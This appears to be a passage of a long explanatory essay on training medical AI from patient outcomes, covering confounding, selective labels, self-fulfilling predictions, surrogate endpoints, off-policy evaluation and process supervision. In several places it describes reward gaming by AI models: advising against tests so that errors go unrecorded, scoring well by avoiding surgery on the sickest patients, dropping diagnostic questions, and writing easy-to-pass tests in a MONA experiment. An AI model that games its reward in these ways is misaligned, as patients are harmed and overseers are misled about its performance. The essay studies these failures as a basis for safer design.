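Two decades later, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues) returned to one of the datasets, which had 14,199 patients. It used a model that adds up a separate curve for each risk factor, plus a few for pairs of factors. The model was slightly more accurate than logistic regression (0.857 against 0.843), and a doctor could inspect and redraw each curve. The asthma pattern reappeared. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk of death, probably because those patients got care earlier or more aggressively.

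The same model gave a lower risk to patients with no recorded result for blood urea nitrogen, a kidney test. Doctors probably skipped the test because these patients looked well. A model that uses missing results is partly copying the doctors' opinion of the patient, even though the developer trained it only to predict deaths.

Editing the curves works when someone notices that a pattern makes no medical sense. People are less likely to notice a subtler pattern, and a large language model has no separate asthma curve to edit. *The risks of risk assessment* gives a more recent example of the same fault in QRISK3, which British general practitioners use when deciding whether to prescribe statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. The model estimates a patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, but its developers ignored statins that patients started during those years, so a low predicted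 risk may partly be due to treatment.

The error can also make a helpful treatment look dangerous. PREDICT, a model based on more than 400,000 people in New Zealand, estimates a person's five-year risk of cardiovascular disease. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes drugs for blood pressure, it predicts a risk of 15%. If her doctor changes only the entry for the drugs to "no", the predicted risk falls to 11%. The likely explanation is confounding, a distortion that arises when treated and untreated patients differ in ways that also affect their outcomes. People who take these drugs have often had high blood pressure for years, and the model does not include that history. A reward based on these predictions would favour telling her to stop her medicine.

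### Patients whom nobody tested

A third problem is that many patients have no recorded outcome. Suppose 1,000 people with similar symptoms come to an emergency department, and doctors test 200 of them for blocked arteries and find 20 blockages. The estimated risk for the whole group is 2% if the developer counts the 800 untested patients as healthy, but 10% if the developer trains only on the tested patients. The first estimate is right only if none of the untested patients had a blockage, and the second only if the tested patients were no more likely than the others to have one. Researchers use the term "selective labels" for outcomes recorded only for the patients whom clinicians chose to test or treat.

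A model could easily exploit a reward with this gap by advising against testing. An unnecessary test leaves a negative result in the record, but a missed blockage may never be recorded, so the model would seldom be penalized for being wrong.

The lecture in which Obermeyer proposed shifting tests to high-risk patients was based on work with Sendhil Mullainathan, which they published in 2022 as *Diagnosing Physician Error*. They trained a model to predict whether testing an emergency patient for a heart attack would lead to a stent or bypass operation, using data from patients whom doctors had tested. They then compared the predicted risks with the doctors' decisions.

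Over-testing was easier to check than under-testing, because every tested patient had a result. Doctors tested many patients whom the model rated low-risk, and those tests rarely found anything to treat.

Under-testing was harder to show. The model also rated many untested patients as high-risk, but their doctors might have had good reasons not to test them, such as a reassuring detail that nobody wrote down. Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore looked at events that enter the record without a decision to test: heart attacks, cardiac arrests and deaths in the 30 days after the visit. They left out patients who were too old or ill to benefit from treatment. If the doctors had known something reassuring, the untested high-risk patients should have done well, but many of them had these events, as the model's predictions implied.

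That evidence shows that the patients were at risk, but not that a test would have helped them. To find out whether testing helped, the study used a natural experiment, a situation in which chance or circumstance gives similar people different care. Emergency doctors test more patients on some shifts than on others, and patients don't choose a shift based on its testing rate. High-risk patients who arrived during shifts with more testing were less likely to die over the following year. The extra testing had no detectable benefit for low-risk patients.

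The doctors were therefore testing too many of one group and too few of the other, and simply cutting the number of tests would have made the undertesting worse. Mullainathan and Obermeyer suggest that doctors consider too few risk factors and give too much weight to obvious symptoms such as chest pain. The weakest step in their argument is the assumption that shifts that test more patients are otherwise the same as shifts that test fewer. If the doctors on those shifts are also better at treating heart attacks, their treatment, rather than the extra testing, saved some of the lives.

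### Predictions that come true because doctors act on them

A model's predictions can also change the outcomes that developers later use to judge it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues give a radiotherapy example without numbers; the following example uses invented ones. Two hundred patients in intensive care could receive a demanding treatment that raises everyone's chance of survival by 20 percentage points. Until now, the hospital has treated all such patients. A model correctly predicts that 60% of patients with a better outlook will survive, and 30% of those with a worse one. The hospital then stops treating anyone whose predicted survival is below 50%.

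| | Predicted survivors | Survivors when all are treated | Survivors under the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 patients with a better outlook | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 100 patients with a worse outlook | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| Both groups | 90 | 90 | 70 |

The model appears more accurate under the new policy, even though 20 more patients die. Suppose it forecasts survival for every patient whose predicted chance of survival is above 50% and death for everyone else. Its forecasts were right for 130 patients under the old policy (60 survivors and 70 deaths) and are right for 150 under the new one. Its AUC for survival, calculated here, rises from 0.65 to 0.77.

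Comparing predicted with actual survival does reveal a problem, because the model predicted 30 survivors in the second group and there were only 10. A common response is to retrain the model on recent data. The new version would predict 10% survival, which would match the records but give doctors an even stronger reason to withhold the treatment. The hospital would also stop producing evidence about whether the treatment works in these patients, because none of them would get it.

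*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how a hospital could miss improvements in ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood when the lungs fail. The hospital might refuse ECMO to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%, including some who have had stem-cell transplants. If ECMO then improved enough to save these patients, the hospital would not find out because it would not be using ECMO to treat them.

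A prediction of death can keep doctors from learning whether it was right, even when it doesn't change whether the patient survives. If doctors act on the prediction by withdrawing treatment from a patient who would have died anyway, the death seems to confirm it, although nobody tested it by continuing treatment. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* also counts such cases as self-fulfilling, because the prediction still affected how the patient died.

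Van Amsterdam and colleagues also describe the opposite case, in which a model helps patients but its measured performance falls. Suppose a hospital has never given a preventive drug, and a model finds one group with a 40% risk of a heart attack and another with a 10% risk. The hospital gives the drug to the first group, and their risk falls to 20%. The two groups' risks are now closer, so the model separates them less well. A hospital that tracked only this separation might withdraw a model that was preventing heart attacks.

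Their paper also proves that if a model's predicted risks match the actual rates both before and after a hospital starts using it, then the hospital's treatment decisions either did not change or changed only where treatment makes no difference. Perfect agreement at both times is therefore a bad sign in a tool meant to improve treatment. Like the paper's other proof, this one covers a simplified setting, and it assumes that the hospital previously treated everyone or no one. In simulations, the harmful pattern did not require unusually large treatment effects. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI nevertheless centres on predictive performance.

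### Better heart tracings and more deaths

Some developers may prefer a measurement from the patient's body, such as blood pressure or an ECG, because it is available quickly and changes in nearly every patient. Doctors call this measurement a surrogate when it stands in for a result that patients care about, such as survival. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is the best-known trial in which a surrogate failed.

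People who have extra, irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress these beats, so it was reasonable to expect them to save lives. CAST randomly assigned patients to one of the drugs or a placebo. It included only patients whose irregular beats the drugs had already suppressed, so a reward based on heart tracings would have given the treatment a nearly perfect score.

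NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo (3.5%). That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Disturbances of the heart's rhythm, which the drugs were meant to prevent, caused two-thirds of the deaths. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) concludes that doctors should not use either drug in such patients, even though the drugs may suppress the irregular beats at first.

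A treatment can affect survival in several ways, and a surrogate measures only one. These drugs reduced the extra beats but evidently also caused fatal rhythms. A correlation between the surrogate and deaths in untreated patients could not have revealed the second effect. Developers can have more confidence in a surrogate if changes in it correlated with changes in survival in earlier trials of similar treatments. Even then, a new drug may have a side effect that the older ones lacked.

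### When hospitals are judged by the same numbers

Doctors and hospitals respond to outcome measures, and their responses affect the data. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates after coronary bypass surgery for individual surgeons or hospitals. These "report cards" were meant to help patients choose well and encourage surgeons to improve, but they also gave surgeons a reason to avoid patients who were likely to die.

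The published rates allowed for how ill each patient was, but only as far as the records showed. Suppose two patients have the same recorded illnesses and an expected risk of death of 4%, but the surgeon can see that one is frail and has a true risk of 12%. Refusing the frail patient improves the surgeon's figures, even if that patient would be more likely to die without the operation.

*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) used national data on older patients to compare these two states with the rest of the country. It covered everyone who might have needed heart surgery, whether or not they had it, because patients whom a surgeon turns away don't appear in that surgeon's record. According to a summary by the University of Bristol, after the report cards appeared, hospitals performed fewer bypass operations on severely ill patients and gave them less effective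 treatments that the cards did not cover.

Patients and hospitals did become better matched, but overall Dranove and colleagues found higher spending and worse health, particularly among sicker patients. They limit this conclusion to the short run, leaving open whether surgeons later improved enough to make up for the harm.

An AI rewarded for patients' survival after surgery would have the same incentive. It could raise its score by advising against operations for the sickest patients, without improving any operation. The developer can remove this incentive by counting deaths among all patients with the disease, whether or not they have surgery.

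The evidence on hospital readmissions is more disputed. Since 2012, Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, has cut payments to hospitals where too many patients return within 30 days. The penalties first covered heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. Recorded readmissions fell, which could reflect better care after discharge, but hospitals can also lower the figure by treating returning patients without formally admitting them. Patients who die at home also don't count as readmissions.

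In *JAMA* in 2018, Wadhera and colleagues linked the programme to a rise in deaths after discharge among patients with heart failure or pneumonia, but not heart attacks. The rise was mainly among patients who died without returning to hospital, which would fit with hospitals turning away people who needed admission. In *JAMA Network Open* the same year, Khera and colleagues also found rising deaths after discharge for both conditions, but the rise had started before the programme and did not speed up once the programme began. The disagreement is hard to settle because the penalties applied across most of the country at once, leaving researchers without a good comparison group. A developer can avoid part of the problem by counting a death as at least as bad as a readmission.

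### What better outcome data cost

Randomly assigning treatment deals with the most problems at once, because it makes the treated and untreated groups alike on average, including in ways that nobody recorded. But Caruana and colleagues point out that randomising patients' care merely to collect cleaner training data is usually unethical. For example, a hospital could not send home a random half of its patients with asthma and pneumonia to measure how many die.

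Randomisation is easier to justify when doctors do not know which option is better, or when a hospital randomises which clinicians receive an AI tool and lets them make the decisions. It remains expensive, and the Penda trial showed that even 9,000 patients can be too few. Trials also tend to have strict entry criteria, so their results may not apply to the older and sicker patients a medical AI will advise on. Researchers can cover more people by combining trial data with ordinary records, but this requires further assumptions.

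Natural experiments use decisions that hospitals have already made, so nobody has to change a patient's care, but they need very large datasets. Suppose some shifts test 10% of high-risk patients and others test 14%, and testing saves five of every 100 patients whose test depends on the shift. Those patients make up 4% of the high-risk group, so the death rates on the two kinds of shift differ by 0.2 percentage points. If the rates are 5.0% and 4.8%, the sample-size formula from the Penda example gives about 183,000 patients for each kind of shift. The result would also apply only to patients whose care depended on the shift, and would show little about patients who would be tested on either kind of shift or on neither.

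Developers who have only ordinary records can try to correct for confounding. *The risks of risk assessment* recommends "prediction under interventions", which means estimating a patient's risk separately under each available treatment. For QRISK3, this would mean predicting what happens if the patient never takes a statin. Developers need records of when each treatment started and stopped, and of everything that affected both the choice of treatment and the outcome. If doctors acted on something nobody wrote down, the estimate can be wrong. Off-policy evaluation, which uses old records to estimate how a new treatment policy would perform, also usually depends on the assumption that all these factors were recorded.

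Adjusting for every available variable can distort the results. In a study of 17 million British adults, smokers seemed less likely than non-smokers to die of COVID-19 after adjustment for lung disease and other factors. Smoking causes lung disease, so the adjustment probably hid part of the harm. The paper had warned against reading the result as cause and effect, but policymakers in France nearly left smokers out of measures to shield vulnerable people. Choosing what to adjust for takes medical knowledge, so even a reward computed from deaths depends partly on expert judgement.

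Developers can sometimes switch to a better outcome using data they already have, as the makers of the cost-based software did with health data. Other outcomes take longer to observe. The CAST drugs changed patients' heart tracings long before anyone could count the deaths, and a developer who trains on survival gets far fewer training signals per year. Someone also has to decide how to compare outcomes, for example how many avoided hospital stays would offset one stroke.

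To address selective labels, researchers need to follow up the patients whom doctors did not test. Linking hospital records to a death register would catch some missed cases at low cost, but it would not detect a heart attack that the patient survived at another hospital. Penda found that phone calls reach only some patients.

The most direct method is to test a random sample of patients who would normally go home. If 0.5% of them have a dangerous blockage, estimating that rate to within 0.25 percentage points takes about 3,100 tests. Those tests would find around 15 blockages. The other patients would accept the inconvenience and any radiation mainly to benefit future patients.

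Correcting for self-fulfilling predictions requires records of whether the doctor saw a prediction before deciding. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. It adds that large datasets may include patients who received treatment despite a poor forecast, or whose doctors had no access to AI. This approach leaves less data to learn from, and the amount shrinks as more hospitals adopt such tools. A hospital that wants to keep learning may have to deliberately withhold the AI's advice from some decisions, even after most of its doctors have come to rely on it.

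## Can a treatment policy be learned from outcomes?

Even an accurate record of a patient's outcome shows only what happened under the treatment the patient received. To train an AI to choose treatments, a developer has to estimate what would have happened under other treatments. This is harder when treatment involves many decisions, because a death at the end doesn't show which decision was wrong.

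### States, actions and a delayed reward

Reinforcement learning treats care as a series of states, actions and rewards. Take a patient in intensive care with septic shock, in which an infection makes blood pressure fall dangerously low. The state is what the AI knows about the patient at a given hour, such as blood pressure and heart rate. The action is the next treatment decision, such as raising the dose of a drug. An hour later the patient is in a new state and needs another decision. The main reward may come only at the end, for example +100 if the patient survives and −100 if not.

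The algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward:

G = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

Each r is the reward after one step. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With hourly decisions and a γ of 0.99, a reward two days away keeps about 62% of its value. With a γ of 0.90 it keeps 0.6%, so a death two days away would have almost no effect on the choice of policy.

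The algorithm handles the delay by working backwards. A state gets a high value if patients in it usually survive. Actions that tend to lead to that state then get a high value too, as do the states where those actions are possible.

A program can learn a game by playing millions of rounds and tracking what each move leads to. Developers can't let an untrained program experiment on patients, so they use records of what doctors did.

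### The AI Clinician

The best-known early attempt was the AI Clinician, a system for treating sepsis that Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. They trained it on about 17,000 intensive care admissions at a Boston hospital and tested it on about 79,000 admissions elsewhere in the United States. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) describes one algorithm that sorts patients' measurements into 750 states and another that picks whichever of 25 treatments should reduce deaths most in each state. The treatments combine five dose levels of intravenous fluid with five of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

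The team estimated that this policy would do better than the doctors had. It also found that deaths were least common among patients who received doses close to the recommended ones. A follow-up paper, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019), gave further technical details and described the work as showing that reinforcement learning can produce useful recommendations from intensive care data.

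The finding about matching doses is weaker evidence than it seems, because a worthless policy could produce the same result. Suppose that doses have no effect on survival and the policy recommends a medium dose for everyone. Doctors give high doses to the sickest patients, 40% of whom die, and medium doses to less ill patients, 10% of whom die. Patients whose treatment matches the policy then die less often only because they were less ill.

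In *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019), Omer Gottesman and colleagues asked whether reinforcement learning systems have all the information that influenced the doctors, how many patients actually provide evidence about the new policy, and whether its recommendations make clinical sense. Russell Jeter and colleagues (2019) examined the treatments that the AI Clinician suggested for individual patients and questioned whether it had learned the best strategy.

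### Evaluating a policy that nobody followed

The question of how many patients count has a precise answer. Off-policy evaluation often uses importance weighting, which gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembled the new policy. Each patient's weight is a product over all T decisions:

w = [π_new(a₁ | s₁) / π_doc(a₁ | s₁)] × … × [π_new(a_T | s_T) / π_doc(a_T | s_T)]

π_new(a | s) is the probability that the new policy chooses action a in state s, and π_doc(a | s) is the same probability for the doctors. The estimated value of the new policy is the average of the patients' total rewards G, weighted by w, which is Σ(w·G) / Σw.

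Suppose doctors give a drug to one in five patients in a given clinical state, and the new policy would give it to all of them. Each patient who got the drug then has a weight of 5, to represent themselves and four patients who did not get it. The patients who did not get it have a weight of zero.

The weights become extreme when there are many decisions. Suppose treatment involves ten decisions, the new policy always makes a definite choice, and the doctor has a 50% chance of making the same choice each time. The chance of matching all ten is 0.5¹⁰, or one in 1,024. Of 10,000 patients, about ten would have treatment that matched the new policy at all ten decisions. Each of them has a weight of 1,024, and the rest contribute nothing.

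If three of the ten matching patients died, the estimated death rate is 30%, with a 95% interval from about 7% to 65%. One more death would raise the estimate to 40%. To get 1,000 matching patients, the developer would need records from about a million patients. The table shows how many of 10,000 patients match at every decision, assuming the decisions are independent.

| Chance of a match at each decision | 10 decisions | 120 decisions |
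|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | None |
| 90% | 3,487 | None |
| 95% | 5,987 | 21 |
| 99% | 9,044 | 2,994 |

Hourly decisions over five days add up to 120, so this method can evaluate only a policy that nearly always agrees with the doctors. Many algorithms therefore restrict the policy to actions that doctors often took in similar patients. That makes the estimate more reliable but leaves less room to improve on the doctors.

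### Why unlimited data would not be enough

More patients would narrow the interval, but they would not remove confounding by unrecorded facts. Suppose a million patients have the same recorded state. Half of them look grey and ill, which the record does not mention. Without a certain drug, 40% of the ill-looking patients and 10% of the others die. The drug prevents a quarter of these deaths. Doctors give it to 80% of the ill-looking patients and 20% of the rest.

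Overall, doctors treat half the patients, so importance weighting gives a weight of 2 to everyone whose treatment matched the policy under evaluation.

| Policy | Death rate estimated from the records | True death rate |
|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 25.5% | 18.8% |
| Treat nobody | 16.0% | 25.0% |

The treated patients die more often because most of them were sicker before treatment. A policy trained on these records would learn to withhold the drug, which would cause 62,500 more deaths per million patients than treating everyone. The margin of error is only about a tenth of a percentage point, so the developer would wrongly conclude, with high confidence, that the drug increases deaths.

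Developers can also lose information when they simplify the record. If the state includes only current measurements, a patient whose blood pressure is rising looks the same as one with the same reading whose blood pressure is falling. The policy then has to treat both patients the same way, although a doctor would treat them differently.

### When to start vasopressin

A more recent study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), reduced the problem to one yes-or-no decision, whether to add a second drug. Doctors first treat septic shock with norepinephrine, a vasopressor. Guidelines suggest adding another vasopressor, vasopressin, if blood pressure remains too low, but give little guidance on when. The study trained a model on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals to decide each hour whether to start vasopressin. The reward combined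 survival in hospital with changes in blood pressure, organ function, norepinephrine dose and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen.

They then compared the learned rule with doctors' decisions for 10,217 patients at 227 other hospitals.

| | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients given vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time from the start of shock | 5 hours | 4 hours |
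| Median norepinephrine dose at that point (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |

When doctors acted as the rule recommended, the odds of death were 19% lower after adjustment (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91). The pattern was consistent across the outside datasets. But the rule would give vasopressin to 87% of patients, while doctors gave it to 31%, so at least 56% of patients never got the drug even though the rule recommended it for them.

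Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, use the study to teach clinicians how to assess such research. One of their concerns is the reward, which subtracted 20 points for a death and added one for a reduction in the norepinephrine dose, so many small gains could outweigh a death. The rule's advantage over the doctors, estimated by importance weighting, was 31 points. Unless survival also earned a bonus, preventing every death could have added at most 20 points, so at least part of the advantage must have come from the other measures in the reward.

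This matters because vasopressin lets doctors lower the norepinephrine dose whether or not it saves lives. Murray and colleagues report that in earlier randomised trials, drugs of this type reduced the need for norepinephrine and similar drugs, but the evidence that they reduced deaths was weak (relative risk 0.95, interval 0.87 to 1.04). The reward therefore favoured vasopressin partly for an effect that doctors already knew about. Kalimouttou and colleagues repeated the analysis with equal weights for all parts of the reward, but that made deaths count for even less. Murray and colleagues suggest a reward in which the other measures can never outweigh a death.

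They also wanted tests with lower discount factors, because they thought the study's range of 0.90 to 0.99 always weighted the long term heavily. But with hourly decisions, a factor of 0.90 already discounts a death two days away almost completely, so this criticism seems weaker.

Confounding is the more serious concern. The model had no information about the source of the infection, how soon doctors controlled it or whether the patient got the right antibiotics promptly. Kalimouttou and colleagues ran several checks, including one on an outcome the rule could not plausibly affect, namely whether deaths fell in odd or even time blocks. They also calculated an E-value, which measures how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain the whole result. For a risk ratio RR above 1, it is

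E = RR + √( RR × (RR − 1) )

When deaths are this common, an odds ratio of 0.81 corresponds to a risk ratio of about 0.90, or 1.11 when inverted, and the formula gives 1.46. An unrecorded factor could explain the result if it made both death and treatment against the rule about 46% more likely. An increase of about 27% for both would be enough to bring the interval to 1. Delayed antibiotics could plausibly have an effect of that size.

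### A randomised trial of earlier treatment

A trial published in *JAMA* in 2026 tested whether starting vasopressin earlier helps patients with septic shock. According to Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026), earlier vasopressin improved neither survival nor other outcomes. Quotidiano Sanità's *Shock settico. Anticipare la vasopressina non migliora sopravvivenza e recupero* (2026) reports that the trial included 3,959 patients in 13 American hospitals, and Europa Press' *Sepsis* (2026) names the research group as Intermountain Health in Salt Lake City.

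*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* appears to describe the same trial. Hospitals alternated between starting vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reached 0.1 µg/kg/min and starting it at 0.4 µg/kg/min. Doctors could deviate when they thought a patient needed something else.

The gap between these thresholds is wider than the gap between the median doses in the 2025 study, which were 0.20 for the rule and 0.37 for the doctors. If starting earlier alone cut the odds of death by 19%, the trial had a reasonable chance of detecting it. That cut would lower a death rate of 40% to about 35%. Detecting this difference takes about 1,500 patients per group by the sample-size formula from the Penda example, and this trial had nearly 2,000 per group if the groups were equal. The trial assigned whole hospitals and let doctors depart from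 the strategy, which would have reduced its power, so it could have missed a smaller benefit.

The result is evidence against starting vasopressin earlier in everyone. The trial did not test the learned rule, which chooses a time for each patient, so the result does not refute that rule. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the critical care specialist Natalie Achamallah points out that the 2025 study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that the researchers plan to use their model in real care. A trial that randomly assigned use of the model would directly test whether it does better than clinicians.

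Observational studies continue to find that patients do better when doctors follow a rule. *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (de Nadal, 2026) covers 155 patients at a single hospital whose protocol set the norepinephrine threshold for adding vasopressin at 0.25 µg/kg/min. Of the patients whose doctors followed the protocol, 30.6% died, compared with 52.6% of the others. Judging by the reported percentages, about two-thirds of the others went without vasopressin despite a high norepinephrine dose. Some of them may have been dying patients whose doctors had decided against further treatment. The paper warns that such differences between patients could explain the result.

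### How the reward changes the policy

Even with perfect records, the developer must decide what counts as success. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, trained policies with different rewards for three intensive care tasks: treating sepsis, setting a ventilator and choosing the intensity of dialysis. One reward was +100 for survival and −100 for death. Another scored changes in the patient's condition at each step, and a third combined the two.

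Their own method, medR, has a language model write a formula Φ that scores how healthy a patient's measurements are. The reward for each step is

R = γ·Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) − λ·(intensity of treatment)

where λ sets how much intensive treatment costs. To see why the difference matters, suppose a reward gives one point for every hour of stable blood pressure. A policy would earn 50 points by keeping a stable patient in intensive care for 50 hours, but only ten if the patient recovered and left after ten. With medR, a patient's condition must improve to earn points, and Φ shrinks over time to discourage delay. Xu and colleagues suspect that the combined reward had taught policies to hold patients in a safe state without helping them recover.

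The table shows importance-weighted scores for each policy, where higher is better.

| Training reward | Sepsis | Ventilator | Dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the doctors' decisions) | −54.5 | −56.9 | −87.6 |
| Survival | −45.3 | −31.1 | −35.0 |
| Patient's condition | −13.1 | −25.0 | −39.0 |
| Survival and condition | −17.7 | −24.3 | −35.6 |
| medR | −12.4 | −19.0 | −34.7 |

Training on survival alone produced the worst learned policy for sepsis and for ventilators. Xu and colleagues attribute this to survival being a noisy signal, since a robust patient may survive poor treatment and a very sick one may die despite excellent care. For dialysis, with only 857 patients, the differences between the learned policies were far smaller than the margins of error.

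Xu and colleagues calculated these scores with a reward that another language model had written, so a policy could score well because its training reward resembled that one. The scores therefore do not show which policy would save the most lives. It is clearer that the choice of reward changed the treatment recommended. Policies trained on the standard rewards tended to recommend higher doses than medR, because those rewards did not penalize high doses.

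The time horizon can matter as much. The AI Clinician's training counted deaths within 90 days, while Xu and colleagues' survival reward counted only deaths before discharge from intensive care. They argue that a policy should be judged only on what it controls. If a patient leaves intensive care in good condition and dies 60 days later, a 90-day reward counts the successful treatment as a failure. But with a short horizon, a policy could earn the full reward by discharging patients who then die on an ordinary ward. Xu and colleagues did not compare the two horizons, so the size of either problem is unknown.

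### What outcome training has achieved in prediction

Outcomes have proved more useful for training models to predict. *Reinforcement Learning over Patient Trajectories for Clinical Reasoning in EHR Foundation Models* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a model trained to continue a health record as a sequence of events, much as a language model continues a sentence. To estimate the risk that a patient will return to hospital within 30 days, the model generates 20 possible futures and calculates the share that include a new admission.

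The team then trained the model by reinforcement learning on 140,466 past discharges. A simulated future earned one point if it agreed with the record on whether the patient had returned within the readmission window, and zero otherwise. With the better of two training algorithms, the AUC for readmission rose from 0.739 to 0.752. At a setting that caught 90% of readmissions, the false positive rate fell by 6.7 percentage points. Training on readmissions alone also improved predictions of return to intensive care and of death in hospital. Gemini 3.7 Flash, a general-purpose language model, reached an AUC of 0.687 for readmission after seeing three examples.

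These gains are modest. Adding an ordinary yes-or-no classifier to the same model produced an AUC of 0.749, and the study used one hospital's data.

The results also depended on the design of the reward and the mix of patients used for training. Some simulated futures ran out of space before 30 days had passed, and when the team counted these as wrong instead of ignoring them, the AUC fell to 0.720, below the untrained model's. Training on the natural mix of patients, in which about four in five did not return, biased the model towards predicting no readmission and lowered the AUC to 0.714.

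The main difficulty in learning treatments is that when a policy recommends a drug the patient never got, there is no outcome to grade the recommendation against. Prediction avoids this difficulty. Whether the patient returned did not depend on what the model predicted, so the developer can grade every prediction against the record.

### Simulated clinics

In a simulation, a developer can observe the result of every possible action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* used this to test whether training on outcomes teaches a model to gather the right information. The study built three artificial clinics, which handled repeat prescriptions, urgent chest or abdominal pain, and doses of drugs that prevent blood clots. A small medical language model, MedGemma-4B, started each case with important facts missing. It could ask about one finding at a time, such as a symptom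 or test result, and then had to choose an action. Its score was

R = U − 0.03 × (number of questions)

where U is the value of the chosen action for that patient's true condition. Because the team had written the rules of the simulation, it could calculate the best possible sequence of questions and actions for every case.

In one dangerous case of abdominal pain, the best policy asked four questions and started emergency treatment, which scored 0.83. After training on this score alone, the model most often asked one question and admitted the patient to hospital without emergency treatment, which scored 0.17.

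A second version of training also gave points for useful questions. Each question earned points in proportion to how much its answer reduced the entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of the patient's possible conditions. A repeated question earned nothing. A third version trained the model separately on asking questions and on choosing an action. The table shows results for the chest and abdominal cases, scored without the points for questions.

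| Training | Average score | Score on high-risk cases | Questions per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.251 | 0.160 | 2.5 |
| Outcome only | 0.285 | 0.098 | 1.8 |
| Outcome plus credit for questions | 0.313 | 0.157 | 2.1 |
| Asking and acting separately, best version | 0.329 | 0.248 | 4.4 |
| The same, at the end of training | 0.304 | 0.158 | 5.0 |

The best possible policy asked about 3.9 questions. Outcome-only training raised the average score, but the model asked fewer questions and did worse on emergencies. Asking 0.7 fewer questions adds 0.021 points on every case, while the 0.062-point drop on these high-risk cases affects only two cases in 60 and so lowers the average by just 0.002.

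The main weakness of the evidence is that the test set contained only these two high-risk patients, so the figures for emergencies illustrate a possible failure but cannot show how common it is. The 35 moderate-risk cases are more informative. The model made 12 attempts at each case, and at least one attempt came close to the best possible score in 38% of cases after outcome-only training and 67% after training with credit for questions, averaged over three training runs. The team chose the best version of the separate training using the test cases, which inflates its results.

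Credit for questions did not help everywhere. In the dosing clinic, its effect depended on the weight that the developer gave it.

| Weight on the credit | Questions per case | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 | −0.012 |
| 0.03 | 1.2 | −0.010 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | −0.036 |
| 0.2 | 4.1 | −0.091 |

A useful question there reduced entropy by about 0.33, so a weight of 0.1 added 0.033 points, just more than the 0.03 points deducted for asking. With that weight, the model asked about as many questions as the best policy, but its average score was still slightly lower than with no credit for reducing entropy, which suggests that it did not use the answers well.

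In the prescription clinic, the team first trained the model to imitate good examples, which brought its high-risk score to 0.195. Outcome-only training then lowered that score to 0.032 while raising the average score from 0.318 to 0.431. Adding credit for questions changed little, and the high-risk score was 0.043. Reinforcement learning had mostly removed the careful questioning that the model learned from the examples.

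It also failed to repair gaps in the examples. When the team removed every high-risk case from the examples for the chest and abdominal clinic, the model never tried emergency treatment, so there was no successful attempt to reward. When the team kept 30% of those cases, training with credit for questions raised the high-risk score from −0.285 to 0.092. But the number of high-risk cases in which at least one of 12 attempts came close to the best score fell from all 14 to two.

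The study used an artificial setting, and no clinical expert had checked its values for U. Apart from the main comparison, most results come from a single training run. The study is good evidence that a model can learn bad habits from a correct outcome score, but it provides only weak evidence about how often this would happen in a hospital.

### Supervising the process instead

In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun made a general case for building AI systems from steps that people can understand and check, instead of optimising for good final results. People can supervise steps even when the results will take years to arrive or nobody can measure them. A system trained on results may also learn to exploit flaws in how they are measured, and this becomes harder for people to notice as the system gets better at it.

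Both arguments have some force in medical AI. A treatment for high blood pressure may take ten years to show its benefit, but a physician can check today whether the model's questions covered kidney disease. Selective labels also let a model score well by not ordering the tests that would reveal its mistakes.

MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, is a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025 to prevent such multi-step tricks. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action if it leads to higher rewards later. MONA trains each action only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval:

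ordinary training: r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …
MONA: r₁ + approval of the first action

Under MONA, an overseer looks ahead and judges whether an action is a sensible step towards a good result, but training never credits the action with later rewards. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were easy to pass, but MONA largely prevented this. A clinical model trained with MONA would get no reward from the clean record that follows a skipped test, so it would learn to skip the test only if the overseer approved.

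The drawback is that the model cannot discover a good action whose benefit the overseer fails to foresee. If physicians wrongly believe that low-risk patients need a stress test, they will approve the test every time, and training will not use the later outcomes that could correct them.

The strongest objection to process supervision in medicine is that it brings back the limits of expert judgement that training on outcomes was meant to overcome. Before the CAST trial, a cardiologist would have approved each step of a treatment that turned out to increase deaths. Likewise, GUIDER's rewards for following a guideline's steps can be no better than the guideline.

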